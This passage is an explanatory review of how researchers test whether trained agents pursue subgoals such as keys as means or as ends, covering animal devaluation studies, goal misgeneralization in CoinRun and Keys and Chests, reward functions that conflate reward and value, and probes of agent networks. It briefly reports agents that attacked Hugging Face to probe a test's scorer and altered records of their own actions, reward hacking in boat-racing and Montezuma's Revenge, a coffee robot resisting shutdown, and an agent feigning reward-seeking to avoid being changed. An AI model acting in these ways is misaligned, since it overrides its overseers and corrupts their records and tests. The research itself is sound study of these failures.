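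The simplest test is to leave the door open from the start. The key is still in the side passage, but the agent no longer needs it.

Another test is to empty the chest. The experimenter places the agent directly in the far room a few times, lets it open the chest and find nothing, and then returns it to its usual corner with the door locked. The agent has had a chance to learn that the chest is worthless, but it has never fetched the key and gone unrewarded. If it had done so often enough, even an agent following a learned chain would stop fetching the key.

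The experimenter can also change the goal, so that a lamp beside the starting corner gives a reward of 1 and the chest gives none. The agent needs a signal that the goal has changed, so this test suits only agents that learned in training to respond to a signal indicating the current goal.

Finally, the experimenter can offer a new object with the same function. The agent first learns in a separate room that a crowbar opens doors. The door there has nothing behind it, so the crowbar earns no reward. The experimenter then puts the crowbar near the start of the maze and moves the key to a far corner.

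The table shows what each account predicts on the first run after a change. In the last row, the agent goes on learning.

| Change | Fixed habit | Learned chain | Planning | Key pursued as an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open from the start | Fetches the key | Could do either | Walks straight to the chest | Fetches the key |
| Chest empty | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Leaves the key | Fetches the key |
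| Lamp pays instead of the chest | Fetches the key | Fetches the key, unless it learned separate values for each goal | Goes straight to the lamp | Fetches the key |
| Crowbar nearby, key moved | Walks to the key's old place | Goes to the key | Takes the crowbar | Goes to the key |
| Chest empty for many runs | Fades slowly, if at all | Stops once the loss of value reaches the key | Has already stopped | Keeps fetching the key |

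In the open-door test, an agent may ignore the key without predicting anything, so the test is not decisive evidence of planning. In a learned chain, an open door has value of its own, and the agent has learned to walk on to the chest when it sees one.

An agent can also pass the empty-chest test without planning. It might use a successor representation, which stores, for each state, how often the agent expects to reach each later state, and store the rewards separately. For example, the expected discounted number of visits to the chest might be 0.91 when the agent holds the key, and the agent multiplies this by the chest's current reward. Once it learns that the chest is empty, the product is zero, and it leaves the key where it is without considering any sequence of actions. A successor representation helps much less in the open-door test, because the agent learned its expectations in a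 maze where the way to the chest led through the side passage. Success on both tests is therefore harder to explain without planning.

### Outcome devaluation

The empty-chest test comes from animal research, where psychologists call it outcome devaluation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, it gets the pellets together with an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. Then it gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers pellets. A control group receives the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it has no reason to dislike the pellets.

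If the first group presses less than the control group, the rats must have remembered what the lever produced and no longer wanted it. Psychologists call such an action goal-directed. If the first group presses just as much, they call the pressing a habit, even though the rats would refuse the pellets if offered them. The final phase must withhold the pellets because the rats could otherwise learn directly that pressing now has an unpleasant result, and they would press less even if the pressing had started as a habit.

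Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to a flavoured food before each test. Before one test the food had the flavour the mouse had earned by pressing a lever, and before the other it had a different flavour, so a full stomach alone could not explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for. Other experiments change the link between action and reward, according to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, and these are the closest animal counterpart to leaving the door open.

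The result depends on how the animal was trained. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes the usual pattern, in which devaluation affects a response after moderate training but not after very long training. Bouton's laboratory found that the amount of training isn't the only factor. Rats that could earn pellets only while a tone sounded still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The rats trained with the tone did form a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of the tones did.

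Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to a behaviour once its result is predictable, though there is no particular reason to expect the same of a neural network. The experiments show that a test result applies to an agent only at one stage of training and in one setting. Bouton also reports that habits weaken in a new context, and that a habitual action can become goal-directed again.

Animal researchers usually divide behaviour into goal-directed and habitual, which is a coarser division than the four accounts of the key. A rat that keeps pressing might be acting from bare habit, following stored values, or pressing because it has come to like it for its own sake. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) adds that goal-directed and habitual control may jointly produce an action. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how researchers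 formalized goal-directed control as model-based and habit as model-free. Under this mapping, a learned chain falls under habit.

Devaluation is harder to carry out on a trained network. A network with frozen parameters carries nothing over from its visits to the far room to later episodes unless it has a memory that lasts between them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two methods for language-model agents trained by consequences. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

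An unannounced phase has to change the network's parameters, which govern behaviour everywhere in the maze, so the agent might stop pursuing the key merely as a side effect of that change. A sensible control would be a copy of the agent that spends the same number of runs in the far room with a full chest, much like the rats that got pellets and injections on separate days. An announcement avoids this problem but works only if the agent can interpret it. The same paper cautions that devaluation tasks are simple enough to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone rules out few explanations.

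### A definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this kind of test into a definition of intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

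In the maze, the agent can fetch the key or walk straight to the door. With a discount factor of 0.99, fetching the key and reaching the chest in 15 steps is worth 0.86, while walking straight to the locked door is worth 0. If the door were certain to open either way, the direct route might take 11 steps and be worth 0.90, which is at least as good as fetching the key. An agent whose goal is the reward in the chest therefore fetches the key intending to open the door. Suppose picking up the key also rings a bell. If the bell were certain to ring either way, the direct route would still be worth 0, so the agent does not intend to ring it.

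In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π),

where EU is expected utility, or how well the agent expects to do by its own standards. *Y* must contain nothing unnecessary. Without that condition, one could add the bell to the open door, and the inequality would still hold. The definition uses a set because an agent can have several reasons that are too weak separately. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition also covers outcomes that an agent intends in some circumstances and not in others.

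The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to run the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed anyway. The definition can also distinguish an agent that wants a key to open a door from one that wants the key for itself. If the door were guaranteed to open, the second agent would still do better by taking the key, so opening the door was not its reason for taking it.

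All this depends on what the agent believes and wants, which an observer cannot see directly. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version that does not require the observer to know the agent's goals. Under this version, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed at what its usual policy would have produced. The set of outcomes must again be as small as possible.

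They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. First, the agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it would adopt a best possible policy after any intervention. Such an agent never switches to a worse route, so if it stops fetching the key when the door is open, the direct route must be at least as good. Second, it must choose its usual policy over the alternative only when the usual policy earns strictly more. Otherwise, if both routes were equally good with the door open, it might keep fetching the key, even though it had originally fetched it to open the door.

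Trained networks are rarely robustly optimal. An agent that has never started an episode with the door open might wander aimlessly when it does. Since that is a change of policy, the behavioural test could attribute an intention to the agent that it does not have. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Intention in this sense concerns what the agent's behaviour depends on, not how the agent adapts, so an agent can have it without planning.

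### A coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, using experiments from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

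Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin, because it kept to its usual policy when the coin was easy to get. An agent trained with coins in varied places collects them instead of heading for the end of the level, so it did intend to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

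Putting a coin in front of the agent does not quite guarantee that the agent gets it, as the definition requires, because the agent still has to collect it. Ward and colleagues also say that checking every combination of possible reasons is infeasible, so they have shown only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. It may still have been part of the reason. Even agents trained only with coins at the end missed the moved coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

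The agent's competence made its failure more informative. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that dies or gets stuck from one that runs skilfully to the wrong place. If an agent gets stuck after a change, an experimenter learns little about what it was pursuing.

Even a competent failure can have several explanations. The agent could have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end, and in ordinary levels both goals lead to the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

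The agent's value estimates did not match this behaviour. The critic, the part of the system that estimates value during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. In Lind's model of a learned chain, the animal tends to choose whatever has the highest stored value, but this agent's policy led it away from the place with the highest estimate. A high value estimate for holding a key would therefore not prove that the policy fetches the key because of that value.

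### Passing with a learned rule

An agent can pass these tests without planning if its training included the same changes. Suppose the door is open in half of the training episodes. When it is open, going straight through earns 0.90 instead of 0.86, so training gradually makes the direct route more likely. The agent learns to fetch the key if the door is closed and to walk through if it is open. It may just have two habits instead of one, even though it is not blindly repeating a route and does not want the key for its own sake. Similarly, the CoinRun agent trained on varied placements may only have learned to head for the coin wherever it appears.

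Only tests with combinations that never occurred in training can provide evidence of planning. An experimenter could train the agent in mazes with a single door, sometimes open and sometimes closed, and then test it in a maze with two doors, an open one leading to the chest and a closed one leading to an empty room. An agent that has learned to go to the key whenever it sees a closed door will do so here, while an agent that plans will not, because it can reach the chest without the key.

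But an agent would also pass with a better rule, such as fetching the key only if a closed door blocks the way to the chest. A large network might well generalize this way from single-door mazes. Each harder layout, such as one with the key locked behind another door, excludes some of the simpler rules, but no finite set of layouts excludes them all.

Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's result that an observer can work out the correct causal model of an environment from an agent's behaviour if the agent responds optimally to all interventions. Such an agent's rules would have to contain, in some form, the information that a planner uses. The agent might still not use that information to form and compare courses of action, so some researchers also examine and change the network's internal activity.

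### Agents that have read about keys

For a language-model agent, it is hard to find a combination that was certainly absent from training. The training text almost certainly described keys and locked doors many times, so the agent may already have learned what a key is for, and an experimenter cannot easily list the situations the text described.

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by instructing it to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", so it treated the first word much as the maze agent treats the key.

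Another of their trials shows how such a test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognized this from the start, and the sentence made it prioritize avoiding harm over being helpful. Either way, the sentence changed more than the one fact it was meant to change. Opening a door in a maze can cause a similar problem, because it also changes what the agent sees.

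*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in mazes, some with keys and doors. The model received each maze as a grid of text symbols and chose one step at a time, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers showed it the whole maze because even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked towards known dead ends when some squares were hidden. In mazes without keys, mirroring or rotating the grid made no significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B's performance, which is evidence that it wasn't relying on habits tied to particular places or directions.

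They then ran about 100 trials in each of three mazes with a key.

| Maze | Is the key useful? | Reached the goal | Took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| The door is gone | No | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, one with a key on it | No | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The perfect score with the locked door is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because the model had to follow an explanation of the key's use rather than work it out. The instructions explained that the key unlocks the door and that the agent must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path.

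Removing the door resembles the open-door test, and the model mostly passed, leaving the key in place in 83 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, and 75 per cent of the others took it towards the key. This is limited evidence that the key attracted it, because there were few such moves and a random wrong step would also often bring it closer to the key.

In the maze with two routes, taking the key had no drawback. An indifferent agent would take each route about half the time, so 67.3 per cent suggests some attraction to the key, unless the model preferred that route anyway. When Arghal and colleagues ran the same grid without a key, the model reached the goal in 75.5 per cent of runs, about four percentage points more often than with the key. They attribute the difference to the bias towards the key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, it could easily be chance.

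They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that it does not always suppress this association in favour of the goal it has been given. This would differ from what Langosco and colleagues observed in another game, where agents trained from scratch collected surplus keys, because those agents had earned rewards by using keys.

The instructions may also have contributed to the attraction. They discussed keys at length and stressed that the agent must pick one up before it can open a door, even though two of the mazes had no door that mattered. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the rules and replace the word "key" with an invented word. If the attraction disappeared, it probably came from what the model had learned about keys, but if it remained, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

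Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the maze and was right about 70 per cent of the time. It located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average but was imprecise about the walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves for the maze decoded by the probe. Of the model's moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were correct in the decoded maze. Some failures may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Overall, however, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

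Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time from activity recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activity recorded afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. At best, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think the model starts with a coarse plan and then concentrates on the next step as it reasons.

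Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because paths through a maze are not random. Predicting that the agent will keep going straight would probably do better. The researchers also trained the probe on the moves that the model went on to make, so the probe could be detecting a forecast of the model's behaviour rather than a plan that the model had evaluated. Most importantly, they trained these probes on mazes without keys, so the results do not show whether the model represents a key as a way of reaching the goal.

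### What agents write about their reasons

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which is also evidence of what they take a resource for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies heavily on such evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The investigators inferred the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts that included their raw reasoning. The agents often gave explicit reasons, which suggested that they attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. This would have been much harder to establish from their actions alone. But some of the agents had altered the record of their own actions, and there was so much material that the investigators depended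 on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the transcripts are evidence of what the agents' choices depended on at the time, not of how the behaviour originated. A model may also write down a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did. An experimenter can test a stated reason by changing the situation. If an agent writes that it needs the key for the door, the experimenter can open the door and see whether the agent still takes the key.

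## When agents pursue a means as an end

If keys always lead to chests in training, an agent's return does not show whether it takes keys to get to the chests or for their own sake. The difference matters only when keys stop being useful, and by then the agent may have finished learning.

### More keys than chests

Barnett proposed a test of this in 2019, and Koch, Langosco and colleagues carried it out in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their paper is an earlier version of the one on CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin. The game, Keys and Chests, is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, one key disappears and the agent gets a reward. Collecting keys earns no reward by itself. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice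 as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. The agent runs out of keys before chests, so every key earns one reward, and taking every key in sight is never a mistake. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, only three of the keys can earn a reward. The agent never encountered a surplus key in training, so it had no chance to learn to leave one alone.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests stayed closed. Koch and colleagues describe the behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

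The paper doesn't report how many surplus keys the agent took, so we don't know how strong the tendency was. It plots average return over the course of training, which is much lower in the mazes with many keys than in those with many chests. This difference is hard to interpret, because the agent can get only as many rewards in a maze as there are keys or chests, whichever are fewer. The two curves are comparable only if that maximum was the same in both kinds of maze.

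A detour for useless keys also reduces the agent's return only slightly. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Koch and colleagues used, a detour of 50 steps before the last chest reduces the value of the chest's reward by about 5 per cent. The agent loses much more if it never reaches the chest, as when it chased the keys in its inventory.

### What the agent might have learned

Koch and colleagues call collecting keys the agent's "behavioral objective", meaning that describing the agent as if it wanted keys helps predict what it does. They do not assume that the network represents such a goal, and the later version of the paper adds that the experiments do not show that the agent learned to search for ways to achieve one.

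A memorized route cannot explain the result, because the mazes varied. But the agent could have a general response to the sight of a key, follow a learned chain of subgoals, or pursue keys as an end. All three would produce the same detours, since the network no longer learns during the test. Further training with surplus keys would help to tell them apart, as repeated runs with an empty chest would in the first maze.

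The agent's pursuit of its inventory is the most informative detail, because reaching the corner of the screen would neither help it open chests nor give it more keys than it already had. It seems to have been drawn to the appearance of keys. Inventories were probably small during training, when there was usually another chest to open, so the agent would have had little practice at ignoring a row of keys in the corner. But it pursued the inventory only occasionally, and this may reflect the limits of its vision more than its aims.

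The later version of the paper suggests that training favours keys over chests because collecting keys is a less sparse goal, meaning that the agent achieves it more often, while still being correlated with reward. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because an agent that can play the training mazes well opens about one chest for every key it picks up. Only a beginner would stumble on keys much more often than it managed to use them.

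Koch and colleagues compare the agent to humans, who evolved to like high-calorie food when it was scarce and still eat it now that it is plentiful.

### Whether varied training removes the effect

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt Keys and Chests to find out how much variety an agent needs in training. What happened to the key collector is now called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Ordinary mazes in the new version have three keys and ten chests, while revealing mazes have ten keys and three chests. Both kinds offer at most three rewards. The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with none and with only revealing mazes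 for comparison. They then tested the agents only on revealing mazes.

Agents trained on a fixed random mixture kept misgeneralizing until about 10 per cent of the training mazes were revealing. A game in which the cheese usually lay in one corner of a maze needed about the same share, while a game in which it usually lay on a dish needed only about 1 per cent. The 2 per cent that greatly improved the CoinRun agents is therefore not a reliable guide for other games.

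A few counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of mazes are revealing. A policy that plays perfectly in the other 99 per cent and scores zero in the revealing ones loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which establishes that such a policy is possible but not how often training will find it.

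They then tried choosing mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. A second program searches for high-regret mazes and trains the agent on them. If the agent wastes time on surplus keys, mazes with surplus keys have high regret, so the agent sees more of them. In theory this solves the problem, because a policy whose worst regret over all possible mazes is close to the minimum also does nearly as well as possible in any selection of those mazes, however rare those mazes were originally.

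In practice the program has to estimate the best possible return. One method uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest. The program then estimates the maximum return as one reward, calculates almost no regret and drops the maze, although the agent is missing two thirds of the reward. Something like this seems to have happened in Keys and Chests, where the agent rarely achieved high returns by chance in the revealing mazes. With this estimate, the more elaborate of the two regret-based methods, which also makes altered copies of promising mazes, did worse than plain random training.

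When the researchers instead calculated the best return exactly, the same method worked in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes was revealing. Designers can rarely do this outside small mazes. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases, so that an agent sent to a maze full of useless keys earns nothing for them.

Varied training can therefore remove the behaviour if it includes enough cases in which the means is useless. But the agent may only have learned a second rule, as with the door that is sometimes open in training. Here, that rule would be to ignore keys when the screen shows many keys and few chests.

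### A reward that pays for the means

The agent in Keys and Chests collected extra keys even though its reward function was correct and gave it nothing for them. Similar behaviour can also arise when the reward function is faulty and rewards the means itself. The later paper by Koch and colleagues distinguishes the two cases by how the agent scores on the reward it was trained on: the score is low if the agent misgeneralizes and high if the reward is faulty.

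Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small the fault can be. Their example has three states:

1. In the waiting state, the reward is 0. If the agent chooses "move", it gets to the means with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is.
2. At the means, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
3. At the end, the reward is *M*, a large number. The agent then goes back to the waiting state.

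Let *M* be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the waiting state, one at the means and one at the end. One round takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, the most any policy can earn.

Suppose the designer's reward function gives 1 at the means instead of −1 but is otherwise correct. A full round earns a proxy reward of 21, or about 0.21 per step, while an agent that stays at the means earns 1 per step.

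| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the means forever and gets the worst true result available. This can happen even when the means gives a reward of less than 1. If the reward is *x*, staying there is better than going round whenever *x* is greater than (*x* + 20)/102, or above about 0.198, so 1 per cent of the final reward is enough.

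The example works only because the agent can stay at the means for as long as it likes but cannot visit the end often, since each visit is followed by a long wait. If the end were as easy to revisit as the means, a small mistaken reward would do little harm.

Marklund and colleagues also describe the fault in terms of value. By their definition, a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

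(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. Value here measures how much better or worse than average an agent will do from a state onward if it acts as well as possible. The means has a reward of −1 but a high value, because the end comes next. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, is enough if *M* is large and ε small.

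In a learned chain, a valuable key does not make the agent stand still holding it, because the agent is reinforced for reaching a better state than the one it was in. If it stands still with the key and receives no reward, the temporal-difference error is γ*V* − *V*, which is zero or slightly negative. If the reward function instead gives the key's value as reward, the agent receives that reward again on every step it holds the key.

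Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding changes in value. Marklund and colleagues cite a classic method by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that adds hints to a reward without changing which policies are better. In the maze, this method would reward the agent for gaining the key and subtract a matching amount for losing it, so, ignoring discounting, the agent would get no extra reward for going round in a circle.

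### Where such rewards come from

Designers sometimes reward an agent for a means to the goal, to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the agent got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the lap.

Reward functions can be learned from human choices. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to the choices, on the assumption that the person prefers the clip with more reward in it. Suppose both clips start in the same place and last one step, and only one ends with the agent holding a key. The person will probably choose that clip because of what the key makes possible later, but the program will fit a function that rewards holding the key itself.

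Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people choose in this way and the program has unlimited one-step comparisons linking all the states, the reward it learns equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, an agent that maximizes this learned reward stays at the means whenever *M* is greater than about 1.01. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. The proof relies on a simple model of how people choose, but a person's choice of the key is still ambiguous because it fits either explanation.

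They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and then lengthen the time. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might assign value to these short successes. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the system would earn the most by repeating the first exercise forever. They acknowledge that a provider would notice and correct this, though another intermediate step might cause the same problem.

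### The top of the ladder

Marklund and colleagues recount a real case from a 2018 experiment on Atari games by Ibarz and others, in which agents learned from reward functions that had themselves been learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect the reward for doing so only once, but it could stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

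According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward function gave the agent reward for being at the top of the ladder because good things usually follow. The case has both features of the three-state example, although the theorem doesn't cover it. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

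An agent that lacked the skill to go on from the ladder would behave in much the same way, so the diagnosis depends on how much learned reward the agent gets at the top rung. In another game, Private Eye, an agent got learned reward for moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different fault, a learned reward for almost catching him.

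The ladder and surplus-key problems would need different remedies. Training the agent on more varied ladders would not help if every ladder rewarded it for stopping at the top, and correcting the reward would not help the key collector, whose reward was already correct.

### Many attachments or a single aim

Making ten per cent of the training mazes revealing was enough to change how agents treat keys, but researchers disagree about what much more varied training would produce. According to shard theory, training leaves an agent with many separate attachments, each active in its own circumstances. Turner, a proponent of the theory whose work on power came up earlier, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it and need not become what the agent wants. On this view, an agent might be drawn to keys when it sees them and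 to chests when it holds a key, without either attraction serving an overall aim.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an online essay, argues that training in a sufficiently varied environment favours wrapper-minds, agents whose every decision serves one fixed goal. Training corrects an agent whenever it falls short of the reward, so training tends towards agents that need little correction. Rules of thumb are good enough in a narrow environment, but in a sufficiently varied one every rule fails somewhere, as "take every key" does when keys are plentiful, and each failure brings another correction. According to the essay, the only agent that escapes correction everywhere is one that represents the reward rule itself and works out what to do from that.

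The second step of the argument explains why the agent would pursue nothing else. In some training situations the agent has very few resources, and any other attachment would distract it and lower its score, so training would gradually remove such attachments. The essay acknowledges that separate attachments are a real stage in an agent's development, that training may stop halfway, as it did with humans, and that the resulting aim may only approximate the reward.

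A critic in the comments replied that the essay conflates how an agent's motives are organized with what they are directed at. An agent with a single aim unrelated to the reward could still earn full reward in training if it understood that a poor score would lead to it being changed. Training could not distinguish it from an agent that wanted the reward. More examples of what the reward rule requires might also improve the agent's knowledge of the rule without making it care about following the rule.

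The critic also suspected that the argument was circular. If any agent that fails to pursue the reward counts as proof that training was not varied enough, the claim predicts nothing. Training might also take a trillion episodes to become varied enough, and by then a capable agent could have found a way to avoid further correction.

The author then argued instead that no agent has room to store a rule for every situation, so in a varied enough world it must be able to produce new rules as it goes. Training would build this ability only if the new rules served the reward, and the ability would have to override older attachments when they conflicted. The critic answered that an agent made up of a collection of attachments could use such an ability when it needed a new rule, and then carry on as before. By then the two agreed that training would probably not aim the agent perfectly at the reward,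 but they still disagreed about whether one part of the agent had to control the rest.

### How the experiments bear on the dispute

The key collector fits the first view fairly well. It was drawn to both keys and chests, and it did not rank them sensibly once keys were plentiful. Its attraction to the keys in its inventory is hard to explain by any single sensible aim, but a single mistaken aim, such as getting as many keys as possible, accounts for most of its other behavior. In CoinRun, the policy ran on past the wall that the critic valued most. This split between policy and critic is weaker evidence for separate attachments than it looks, because the critic does not choose the agent's actions.

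The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues support one premise of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. Attachments that reduce reward tend to disappear when the agent meets enough situations in which they reduce it, and a program that seeks out such situations can speed this up. But the experiments measured return, and their theorem about regret also concerns return. An agent with one aim and an agent with many well-adjusted attachments could satisfy the theorem equally well. The training was also far less varied than the training discussed in the essay, since each game mixed only two kinds of small maze.

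Testing how the motives are organized would require mazes that resemble neither kind. For example, agents trained on both kinds could face six keys and six chests, with three of the chests walled off. An agent that had learned to leave keys behind only when keys outnumber chests would probably collect all six. An agent that took keys only for the chests it could reach would stop at three.

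## Signs of future subgoals inside trained networks

In test mazes, researchers can infer what an agent is pursuing only from its movements. They can also search the network's internal activity for information about later events. If the network already represents the table the agent will build while the agent is still gathering wood, the agent may be gathering the wood to build it. But a network can contain information about the future for other reasons.

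### What a probe has to beat

Suppose the network of an agent in the key maze produces 512 numbers at each step. An experimenter records these numbers over many episodes and labels each record "yes" if the agent picked up the key within the next 20 steps, and "no" otherwise. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and compares it with a cut-off. A program finds the weights that best separate the "yes" records from the "no" records, without changing the agent. The experimenter then tests the probe on new episodes.

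Suppose the probe is right 90 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of the labels are "no", a probe that always answers "no" is right 70 per cent of the time. A second probe, trained on the agent's observations instead of its internal activity, might reach 88 per cent, because an agent already walking down the side passage nearly always ends up at the key. In that case, using the internal activity improves accuracy by only two percentage points over using the observations.

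This second probe is the baseline. If it is too simple, it may miss a pattern in the raw observation that the agent's network has merely rearranged into a more readable form, and the first probe's better score could then be mistaken for evidence of a plan. If the agent has a memory, its activity may also reflect earlier observations, so a fair baseline should receive those too. But an agent might work out a plan entirely from its current observation, and a good enough baseline could then predict the same future from that observation. A tie between the two probes therefore does not prove that the agent has no plan.

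### Attacking a tower or just dealing damage

Berner and colleagues, who developed the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five, looked inside their agent because it is often hard to tell why it does something. When its heroes hit an enemy tower, the agent might be planning to destroy the tower, or it might just be dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tried to answer this with decoders, small networks that do the same job as a probe. Each decoder took in the agent's hidden state, the internal activity that its memory layer carries from one step to the next. From this it predicted events such as the destruction of a particular building or a hero's arrival in a particular part of the map.

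The label for each moment depended on how soon the event came:

*y*ₜ = max(γ*y*ₜ₊₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is therefore 1 just before the event and slightly smaller at each earlier step. The agent acted 7.5 times a second, so the label is about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away and about 0.47 when it is 90 seconds away.

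The training data came in 34-second segments, which often ended before the event. When they did, the training program took the decoder's own prediction at the end of the segment and discounted it back to earlier moments, much as temporal-difference learning uses one estimate to correct another. Berner and colleagues caution that these numbers are not true probabilities. An output of 0.47 could mean an attack that is certain to come in 90 seconds or a 60 per cent chance of one in 30 seconds.

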